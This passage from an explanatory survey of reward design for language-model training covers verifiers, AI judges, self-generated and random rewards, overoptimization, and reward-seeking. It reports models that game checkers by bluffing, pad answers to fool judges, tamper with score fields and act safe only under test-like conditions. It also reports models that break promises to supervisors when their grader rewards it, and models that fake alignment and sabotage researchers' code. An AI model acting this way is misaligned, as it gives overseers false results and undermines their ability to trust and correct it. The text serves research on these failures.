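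The models were small, and the experiment rewarded the bluff on every buggy program, as if the tests always missed the bug. A test suite that caught most bugs would reward bluffing less often. Even so, the result is a warning about how designers set rewards. Although the checker never accepted an invalid counterexample, training could still teach the model to give answers it had reason to think were false. On some of the logic puzzles, a simple probe of the collapsed model's internal activity could still recover the correct verdict.

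### Adding human examples to a checker

A repair can pass every test and still be useless to a programmer who no longer recognizes the code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, added human examples to the reward to address this. Their method, VARL, trains a discriminator to tell human repairs from the model's, much as adversarial IRL does, and multiplies two numbers:

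reward = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) × (estimated probability that a human wrote it)

An ideal discriminator estimates the probability that a person wrote a repair as h/(h + m), where h is how often people produce that kind of repair and m is how often the model does. A repair that passes the tests receives this estimate as its reward, and one that fails receives nothing, even if it looks human-written. Suppose people rewrite the whole program in 5 percent of their repairs and make small edits in the rest, while the model rewrites it in 45 percent. A passing rewrite then gets a reward of 0.05/0.50 = 0.10, and a passing small edit gets 0.95/1.50 = 0.63, so the model shifts toward small edits. Once it makes them as often as people do, both kinds receive 0.50 and the reward no longer favors either.

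The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 22,000 buggy programs, each paired with a human-written repair. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50 to 65 percent and kept the edits about as small as those in the human repairs. Training on the tests alone reached a similar success rate, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to. Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

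In a second task, story writing, VARL raised the rate at which an AI judge preferred the model's stories to human ones from 2 to 22 percent. The reward in that task was also an AI judge's preference, so it was only loosely "verifiable".

People contribute more to evaluation with a discriminator than with tests alone. They write the example repairs, and researchers choose which features the discriminator sees. In the repair task, the researchers first removed the model's reasoning because the human examples had none, and the discriminator could have used that difference to tell every model answer from a human one.

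### Judging by written principles

For most requests, such as how to answer an angry customer, nobody can write a test. *Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a language model's judgment instead, guided by a list of written principles. It has two stages:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticizes its own answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
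2. The model writes two answers to each new prompt, and a language model picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

The second stage is ordinary RLHF with an AI replacing the human annotator, so researchers call it reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The reward measures how well an answer fits the judging model's interpretation of the principles. People write the principles, and the judge learned what words like "harmful" mean from human text and earlier training. The original system also kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used AI feedback only for harmlessness.

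A *rubric* is more specific than a few general principles, because it lists what a good answer to one particular prompt should contain. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to turn each prompt into a checklist and another to check the answer against each item. The reward is the share of items that pass. In the paper's example, the answer must have three bullet points, mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", so an answer that meets two of these conditions earns 2/3.

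Splitting the judgment into several yes-or-no questions makes it less noisy. A single yes-or-no verdict can have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, but an average of ten independent verdicts has one of at most 0.16. The method improved scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by up to 11.1 points. Its main disadvantage is that it gives partial credit, so an answer can score 2/3 and still be useless because it missed the item that mattered.

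The errors also have to be fairly independent, and AI judges often make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges together were worth about two independent votes. Judges also tend to be lenient. On science rubrics, a weak judge passed 19.8 percent of the items it should have failed and failed only 4.4 percent of those it should have passed. A strong judge applied its medical rubric more reliably, but when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts. The rubric had missed something, which a better judge can't correct.

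### The reward system of Step 3.5 Flash

Developers often combine these methods. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) documents the rewards behind an open model with 196 billion parameters:

| Task | Source of the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Logic, code and following instructions | Rule-based checkers |
| Science and mathematics | A model that verifies the answer |
| Open-ended requests | A reward model that reasons before it compares the answer with a fixed reference |
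| Web search | A language model that scores whether the answer names the right entities |
| Research reports | A language model with a rubric |

In science and mathematics, an internal model trained for 450 steps with a verifying model scored 2.0 percent higher on average than one trained with a standard rule-based checker. This fits the evidence that rule-based checkers reject many correct answers.

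For open-ended requests, the reward model generates reasoning about the two answers and then outputs its confidence that the new one wins. The system converts this confidence into a win rate with the Bradley–Terry formula. It also penalizes long answers and gives zero to answers with invented citations or overconfident claims.

The reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, as in the 16/64 problem. StepFun therefore applied process scoring to the reward model itself. During training, a second model, MetaRM, lowered the reward model's reward when it reached a correct preference through faulty reasoning. After 200 training steps, the version trained with MetaRM did 0.5 to 3 percent better on every benchmark.

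Human decisions shape the system in many places. For example, the report judge originally used three grades: satisfied, partially satisfied and unsatisfied. The middle grade often didn't match experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the grades to pass or fail. The experts' preferences thus determined how the judge's grades became rewards, though the experts didn't have to read every report.

### Judging research proposals

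AI judges are most useful where no program can check the work, but that is also where it is hardest to tell whether the judges are any good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judges on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

Estimated agreement among experts was 53 percent before the discussions and 68 percent afterward, counting only scores in which the researchers had strong confidence. The benchmark keeps pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Estimated human agreement with the labels on these pairs is 77 percent.

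The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the test provides little evidence about which models are better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, since the researchers seemed to spend only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both figures. Agreement with the experts is also a limited measure, because a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, and the labels don't record which proposals would have led to good research.

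Still, 60 percent is a poor basis for a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a training study, on a different kind of task, in which judges with 81 percent accuracy or less made the model worse than before training, while judges with 92 percent or more improved it.

### Signals from the model itself

Using the model being trained as the judge requires the fewest extra resources. Dash and colleagues had one model write answers and check them against a checklist, using the same parameters for both tasks. The model could then raise its reward by checking more leniently. Its measured reward rose while its score on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. The researchers call this *always-yes collapse*, and preventing it required labeled examples and a penalty for approving too often.

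Other methods, such as *majority voting*, produce rewards without asking the model for a verdict. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the key, and every response that matches it earns 1, while the rest earn 0. Suppose the right answer is 12 and the model's eight attempts are 7, 7, 9, 10, 14, 15, 20 and 31. The majority answer, 7, is wrong, but six of the eight rewards are correct because six wrong answers get 0. This explains how, at the start of one experiment in Gupta and Joshi, 92 percent of the rewards were right when only 37 percent of the majority answers were. The 92 percent is less reassuring than it looks, since in the example training reinforces only the two wrong 7s.

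Majority voting can produce large gains, such as raising Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) suggests where the gains come from by showing theoretically that majority voting and most confidence rewards *sharpen* the model's existing distribution, making likely answers more likely. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), this helps when the first majority is right and hurts when it is wrong.

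Here is what full sharpening would do to three problems:

| Problem | Right answer before | Most common wrong answer before | Right answer after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 0% |

Average accuracy rises from 47 to 67 percent, although the model gets no outside information about which answers are right. But it can no longer solve problem C, which it used to get right one time in five. Real training shows the same pattern. Across three models, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learned to solve only 0.7 percent, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

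### Confidence and gradients

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can count. *Confidence rewards* work on any text, because they score an answer by how sure the model was of each token. Some versions score only the probability that the model gives to a reference answer after its own reasoning. These versions need no checker, but people or another source must still supply the reference answer, so they use the same kind of information as verifiable rewards.

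Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, use a less obvious signal. For each answer they calculate the gradient g, which describes how changing the model's parameters would change the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. A small gradient suggests that the answer already fits the model well. The raw score is

S = −√T × ‖g‖

where T is the number of tokens and ‖g‖ the size of the gradient. The square root is there because averaging over more tokens makes the gradient smaller. Answers of about 250 tokens had gradients of around 180, and answers of about 1,000 tokens had gradients of around 90. Multiplying by √T gives roughly 2,850 in both cases. Without this correction, the model's answers grew much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The method then ranks the eight answers to each prompt and spaces their rewards evenly from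 −1 to +1.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on math problems only:

| Reward | Math average | Code average | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 42.6 | 9.7 | 47.2 |
| Correct answers | 67.1 | 31.5 | 43.2 |
| Confidence | 66.5 | 38.5 | 43.0 |
| Gradient size | 69.8 | 40.4 | 43.1 |

The model's score rose more when it was rewarded for the size of its own gradients than when it was rewarded for right answers, but part of that gain may not come from learning mathematics. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 43 percent on a set of grade-school problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 68 percent. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at arithmetic, so it was probably failing for some other reason, such as not presenting its answers in the expected form. *Reasoning or Memorization?*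 (2025) likewise warns that a mismatch in prompt format can make a base model's initial accuracy look too low. In that case, almost any training that made the model's output more regular could raise its score.

### Gains from random rewards

As an extreme control, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given out by coin flip. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

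A coin flip carries no information about which answer is right. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to land above the group's average, so in a single small update the expected push is zero. Researchers disagree about what improves the model instead:

- *Clipping.* The training algorithm limits how far each update can move a probability. If the limit is 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise all the way to 1 without reaching it, but can fall only to 0.72. Random pushes may therefore favor what the model already tends to do. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that this bias is too small to explain the gains, and that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.
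- *Memorized problems.* Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of them, against 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Training may just make it easier to recall the answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding *incorrect* answers improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo, and also suspects memorization.
- *Existing ability.* A stronger model produces fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so chance does it less damage.

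Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2, an open model whose developers published checkpoints (saved versions) from throughout its training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorized, and the model still improved greatly in some runs. They also trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, so any difference in improvement had to come from the checkpoints. The later checkpoint, from just after the developers switched to more focused training data, improved more.

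The average gains are much smaller than those of the best runs. When both checkpoints trained on answers from the earlier one, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but its mean gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. Finding the run that reached 80 percent requires a test with known answers, so choosing it adds information that the rewards did not provide. But with answers from the later checkpoint, the mean gain was 13.7 points, which is too large for a single lucky run to explain.

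In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23 percent. Since there was no problem to solve in either case, the training must have made the model better at using skills it already had.

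A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward about which answers are right. The same caution applies to the gradient and confidence results, especially because their main comparison has no run with random rewards. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, 44 used a Qwen model. A more convincing test would include random rewards, models from other families, and problems written after the models' training data was collected.

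Self-generated rewards can still be useful. As Mao and colleagues point out, a math problem already implies its answer, so a model can improve by getting better at working it out, without any new facts. This is why sharpening helps with problems A and B. Problem C needs an outside signal because the model's own votes favor the wrong answer.

A small amount of outside checking can help a lot. In one study in Gupta and Joshi, researchers used majority voting but required a Lean proof of the winning answer. Across nine benchmarks, one model averaged 35.40 with this reward and 35.56 with the correct answers. In another study, using correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

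## What does an agent learn to pursue when its signal is imperfect?

Checkers, judges and raters all make mistakes, so almost every agent trains on a signal that differs somewhat from what people want. An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a signal with no errors, because the signal covers only the situations that came up in training.

Suppose the warehouse robot gets its +10 reward when a scanner at the shelf reads a box's label. After a label peels off, the robot learns to carry labels to the scanner and leave the heavy boxes behind. It now gets the reward for doing something nobody wanted, which is called *reward hacking* or specification gaming.

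Now suppose nobody can fool the scanner, but a red sign hung over the shelf throughout training. The robot may have learned to take boxes to the sign. This makes no difference until someone moves the sign to a bare wall. The robot then delivers a box there, and the scanner correctly gives no reward. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the reward is right but the agent has learned a goal that matches it only under the training conditions.

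Unwanted behavior earns a high reward in reward hacking but a low one in goal misgeneralization. The chatbot that flattered users to get a thumbs-up and the models that bluffed because a checker rewarded bluffing were both hacking their rewards. Inverse reward design tries to prevent such failures by treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as an exact statement of it.

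### Fooling a judge that has the answer

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Another small model acted as judge. Given the problem and the correct answer, it scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness.

The judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on new problems peaked early and then fell. One model had learned to fill its responses with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give them high scores. Giving the judge the right answer did not prevent this hack. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5 percent of the test problems before this training and 1.9 percent after it.

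The drop in accuracy here was obvious, but hacking can be harder to see. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four deliberately flawed environments. The models learned to appear safe only in situations that looked like tests, to overstate how sure they were of their answers, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to tamper with a score field that the designers had left exposed. In some cases, the models' ordinary performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

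### The right reward and the wrong goal

In the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin (recounted in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Both goals earned the same reward in every training level. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior, has a similar problem because many rewards can explain the same behavior.

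Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* explains how the problem can arise in an actor-critic agent that plans ahead. The agent has to evaluate a plan before carrying it out, but the reward function responds only to what has happened, so the agent relies on its learned value function. Training brings the value function closer to the rewards, but only for the kinds of situation the agent has experienced. An inventive plan leads to a new kind of situation, where the value function and the reward can differ.

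In the warehouse, the robot's value function gives 10 for arriving under the red sign with a box. When the robot first delivers a box to the bare wall, the reward is 0, so the TD error is −10. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate drops to 5. The robot will stop going there after a few wasted trips. Byrnes worries more about plans where the correction comes too late, such as an AI system's plan to copy itself out of a laboratory or to edit its own reward function.

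Byrnes thinks the clearest examples come from people. Many people avoid highly addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. The brain's innate reward function would respond strongly to the drug, but their learned values keep them from taking it. Some people go further and change the reward to match their values. An alcoholic, for example, may take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. We approve of this because we see it from the agent's side, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent that first ignored it and then rewrote it.

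More training in more situations brings the value function closer to the reward, which reduces goal misgeneralization. But if the reward contains errors, a closer fit also makes the agent better at exploiting them. Byrnes calls the two dangers under-sculpting and over-sculpting. Stopping the updates after a set time would be the simplest compromise, but Byrnes considers it too crude and doesn't claim to have a good solution.

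### Higher scores, worse answers

Even a very accurate reward model can fail when an agent optimizes against it. Suppose the quality of a language model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 5, and a reward model scores nearly all of them exactly right. But one answer in a thousand is a worthless string of brackets, which the reward model scores 10. A developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

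| Answers generated | Average score of the one kept | Its average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers helps because the brackets rarely appear in any of them. Among a thousand answers, the brackets appear 63 percent of the time, and whenever they do, an answer containing them scores highest. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers increasingly common. The KL penalty is meant to limit this *overoptimization*.

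Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people rate answers throughout many training runs would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on the gold model's choices, optimized language models against these models, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model. As optimization continued, the scores from the trained reward models kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

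When the language model generates n answers and keeps the best-scoring one, the gold score follows a simple curve:

gold score = d(a − b × d)

The score is measured from its starting level, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers, and returns to zero when d is 4. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets.

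A KL penalty keeps the distance d small, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate at a given distance. The penalty also limits how much the language model can learn, and Ackermann and colleagues note that some developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

### Avoiding narrow peaks

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the policy changes, but this is costly, though effective. Ackermann and colleagues propose a cheaper method that steers training toward answers the reward model scores accurately. They assume that two answers with nearly the same meaning should be about equally good. If a few extra brackets raise a score from 1 to 5, at least one of the scores is wrong. A policy is probably exploiting an error if its high score depends on such details, but probably not if small changes to its answers barely affect the score.

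Their method, *gradient regularization*, maximizes

expected score − c × ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the expected score, meaning how steeply the score changes as the policy's parameters change, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Near a narrow peak, the score changes steeply with small changes in the policy, so the penalty is large. In the experiment with the math judge, the gradient grew as the hacking began. (Wen and colleagues' gradient reward used a different gradient, that of an answer's log-probability.)

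The method computes the gradient, takes a small step along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference between the two to reduce ‖g‖². In one set of math runs, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the answers.

These are the accuracies on GSM8K after training with the judge:

| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter model | 1.5-billion-parameter model |
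| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization did best, but using a better reward helped more. When a rule-based checker replaced the judge, the two models reached 52.1 and 72.9 percent without any penalty.

On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers beat reference answers 59.2 percent of the time when it was trained with gradient regularization, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 44.2 percent with no penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the training preferences and also judged the answers, so this comparison doesn't show which answers people would prefer.

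A related technique keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the frozen reference model with the current one. In a summarization test with a gold reward model, the technique raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, higher than the 68.5 percent of a standard 2.8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The technique didn't help the strongest of the four models tested.

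The theory behind the method assumes continuous actions, but text consists of discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues raise a more practical concern, that a reward model may be wrong over a broad region. They didn't see this in their experiments, but a bias toward flattery could well work this way. If a reward model favors flattering answers however they are worded, small changes won't affect the score, and gradient regularization won't detect the bias.

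Changing the form of the reward can also help. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden misbehavior. They first rewarded each investigation separately. One version based the reward on how concerning the findings were, and another rewarded the auditor for finding a behavior the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

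A judge that compared two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find, or the auditor would have raised too many false alarms. Their best auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

### Is reward the agent's goal?

A robot that carries loose labels to the scanner might just have a habit of carrying labels, or it might represent the scanner's reward and look for ways to get more of it. The two kinds of robot behave alike as long as the scanner accepts loose labels. If it stops accepting them, the first kind keeps bringing them until training removes the habit, while the second starts looking for another way to trick the scanner as soon as it learns of the change.

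Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people too readily assume the second kind of agent. In the policy-gradient updates described earlier, reward determines how strongly training reinforces the computations that led to an action. The policy need not represent reward or pursue it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an example credited to Turner of a robot with a pattern like "if there is trash in the center of view, grab it". Reward can build this pattern even if the robot has no concept of reward.

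On this view, an agent also has no automatic reason to seize control of its reward. If it has never tampered with the scanner, training has never reinforced tampering. An agent that cares about tidy floors might even avoid tampering, because further training could then change what it cares about. Byrnes's example of people who refuse addictive drugs supports this point.

One reply accepts Turner's description of training but points out that reasoning about reward is also a computation that training can strengthen. An agent that works out what its grader rewards will often score well, so such reasoning should become more common if it ever appears. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning could start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training was diverse enough. The rarer the reasoning was at first, the more diverse the training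 had to be.

Byrnes's account gives another reason to expect reward-seeking or similar behavior. If training keeps improving the value function's predictions of reward, an agent that plans with those predictions will choose plans that exploit the reward's errors. It could therefore act much like a reward-seeker even if getting reward is not its explicit goal. Byrnes also points out that a penalty for lying is hard to distinguish from a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function penalizes only detected lies.

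Turner's argument therefore shows that seeking reward isn't an inevitable result of training on it. Whether it happens in practice is an empirical question.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, define a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and would behave differently if it believed the grader rewarded something else. This differs from reward hacking. A coding model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may be following a narrow habit without reasoning about reward, and a reward-seeker may behave well if it believes that its grader rewards good behavior.

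Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants is an unreliable test, because the model may suspect it is being tested and adjust its behavior. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 recognized the setup and submitted the code that users supposedly wanted. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs through *synthetic document finetuning*, further training on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat a false claim as fact.

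Changing only a model's belief about what graders like doesn't show whether it is seeking their approval. If documents say that graders like a certain style of code, the model might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a less direct inference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

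The experiment therefore sets two authorities against each other and uses two copies of each model. One copy learns that the grader rewards a feature, such as compact list comprehensions in Python, while users prefer the alternative, ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

(rate of the feature when the grader wants it) − (rate when the grader wants the opposite)

If 80 percent of the first copy's programs use comprehensions and 30 percent of the second copy's do, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that always sides with users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. Each belief came from about 4,600 documents. These described what the authorities wanted but not how AI models responded, so that the model couldn't imitate a described response.

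The researchers first tried this on three models they had trained to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, the gaps favored the authority each model had been trained to please.

They then tested checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When two other authorities conflicted, the gap changed comparatively little.

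A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

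The late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. A fixed habit of finishing tasks or keeping promises can't explain the 78-point difference there. This result goes against Turner's essay if the essay is read as saying that trained models don't pursue reward. But the difference was only 16 points at the earlier checkpoint, which fits Turner's weaker claim that reward doesn't automatically become the goal.

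Other signs were more direct. When asked for a random odd number, one late checkpoint answered 4 after reading stray text about a grader that rewarded even numbers. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent.

### How far the result goes

The documents may have favored the grader in a way the researchers didn't notice. For example, a coding model may find a claim about code graders more relevant to a coding task than a claim about company leadership. A constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training, but the gap might also have grown because later checkpoints were better at recalling the documents about graders. Each set of documents also had the unintended effect of making the earlier checkpoint break its promise far less often,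 probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

The definition includes models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it only to avoid being retrained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favor. One model might care about reward in the current episode, for example, and another about how strongly training reinforces a particular action. These motives lead to the same behavior in training but could lead to different behavior afterward.

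The finding also may not apply to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This is one person's project from a training course, but the code and outputs are public. The different result could come from the amount or variety of training, the models' abilities or details of the method.

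### Which habits does training spread?

Testing such explanations requires measuring what makes a behavior more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a quantitative framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training setups and models.

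A simplified calculation shows what a training pressure is. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts have some trait, and training makes each attempt slightly more or less common according to its reward. The share then changes by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the average reward with the trait and r₀ the average without it. If the grader is always right, a model that seeks reward and one that does what its developers intend earn the same, so r₁ − r₀ is zero and training doesn't favor either. If the grader accepts a forbidden shortcut on 5 percent of tasks and only the reward-seeker takes it, the reward-seeker can earn up to 0.05 more per task. Training then favors seeking reward, although very slowly while it is rare.

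The variety of training can matter too, as it did in the toy model of *Physics of RL*. Variety could favor reward-seeking even when every trait earns the same reward. For example, suppose a robot gets 12 rounds of training, and each round doubles the weight of every pattern that helped. A different habit helps in each building, such as following a particular wall. Working out what the scanner rewards helps in every building, but this pattern starts with a hundredth of the weight of each habit.

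| Buildings | Rounds in each | Growth of each local habit | Growth of the general strategy | Final ratio, general to local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 4,096 times | 4,096 times | 0.01 |
| 2 | 6 | 64 times | 4,096 times | 0.64 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 times | 4,096 times | 5.12 |

With four buildings, the general strategy has overtaken the local habits. This could help explain why the effect appeared in o3 but not in Olmo, though nobody has shown that the difference comes from how varied their training was.

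Greater variety favors reward-seeking over narrow habits, but not necessarily over doing what the user wants. That strategy also works in every building, and it may start out more common in a language model that has read a great deal about helpful people. Whether reward-seeking has an advantage over it depends on the grader's errors. Measuring that advantage is difficult because researchers have to identify reward-seeking, and the two strategies look the same wherever the grader is right.

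This also complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, adding training situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different behavior. When the coin's position in the level varies, an agent that always runs right earns less reward. But a reward-seeker will go wherever the coin is, because that earns the reward. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing a reward-seeker's misbehavior may change only its beliefs about what is rewarded.

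### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Training that teaches a model to hack rewards can also make it seek reward more generally. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack. One, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had a grader gap of 86 points for list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. The other, based on Kimi K2.5, had not learned to hack as thoroughly, and its gap changed much less.

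In a November 2025 study by Anthropic and Redwood Research, MacDiarmid and colleagues found broader effects. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic used in its real training, and the model learned to cheat, as expected.

The model also began to misbehave in ways that training hadn't rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study.

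The sabotage earned no reward, so simple reward-seeking doesn't explain it well. A more likely explanation is that the model misgeneralized from a reward hack. On this account, it had learned from human text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, so training it to cheat made those more likely too.

Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training was more effective, as was preventing the cheating.

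The most informative remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable. The model still learned to exploit them, but this no longer led to the wider misbehavior. The reward for cheating was the same with either prompt, so the difference must have come from what cheating meant in context, since permitted cheating was not a sign of disobedience or bad intent.

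Inoculation prompting leaves the model with the habit of exploiting tests, and Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to some undesirable generalization.
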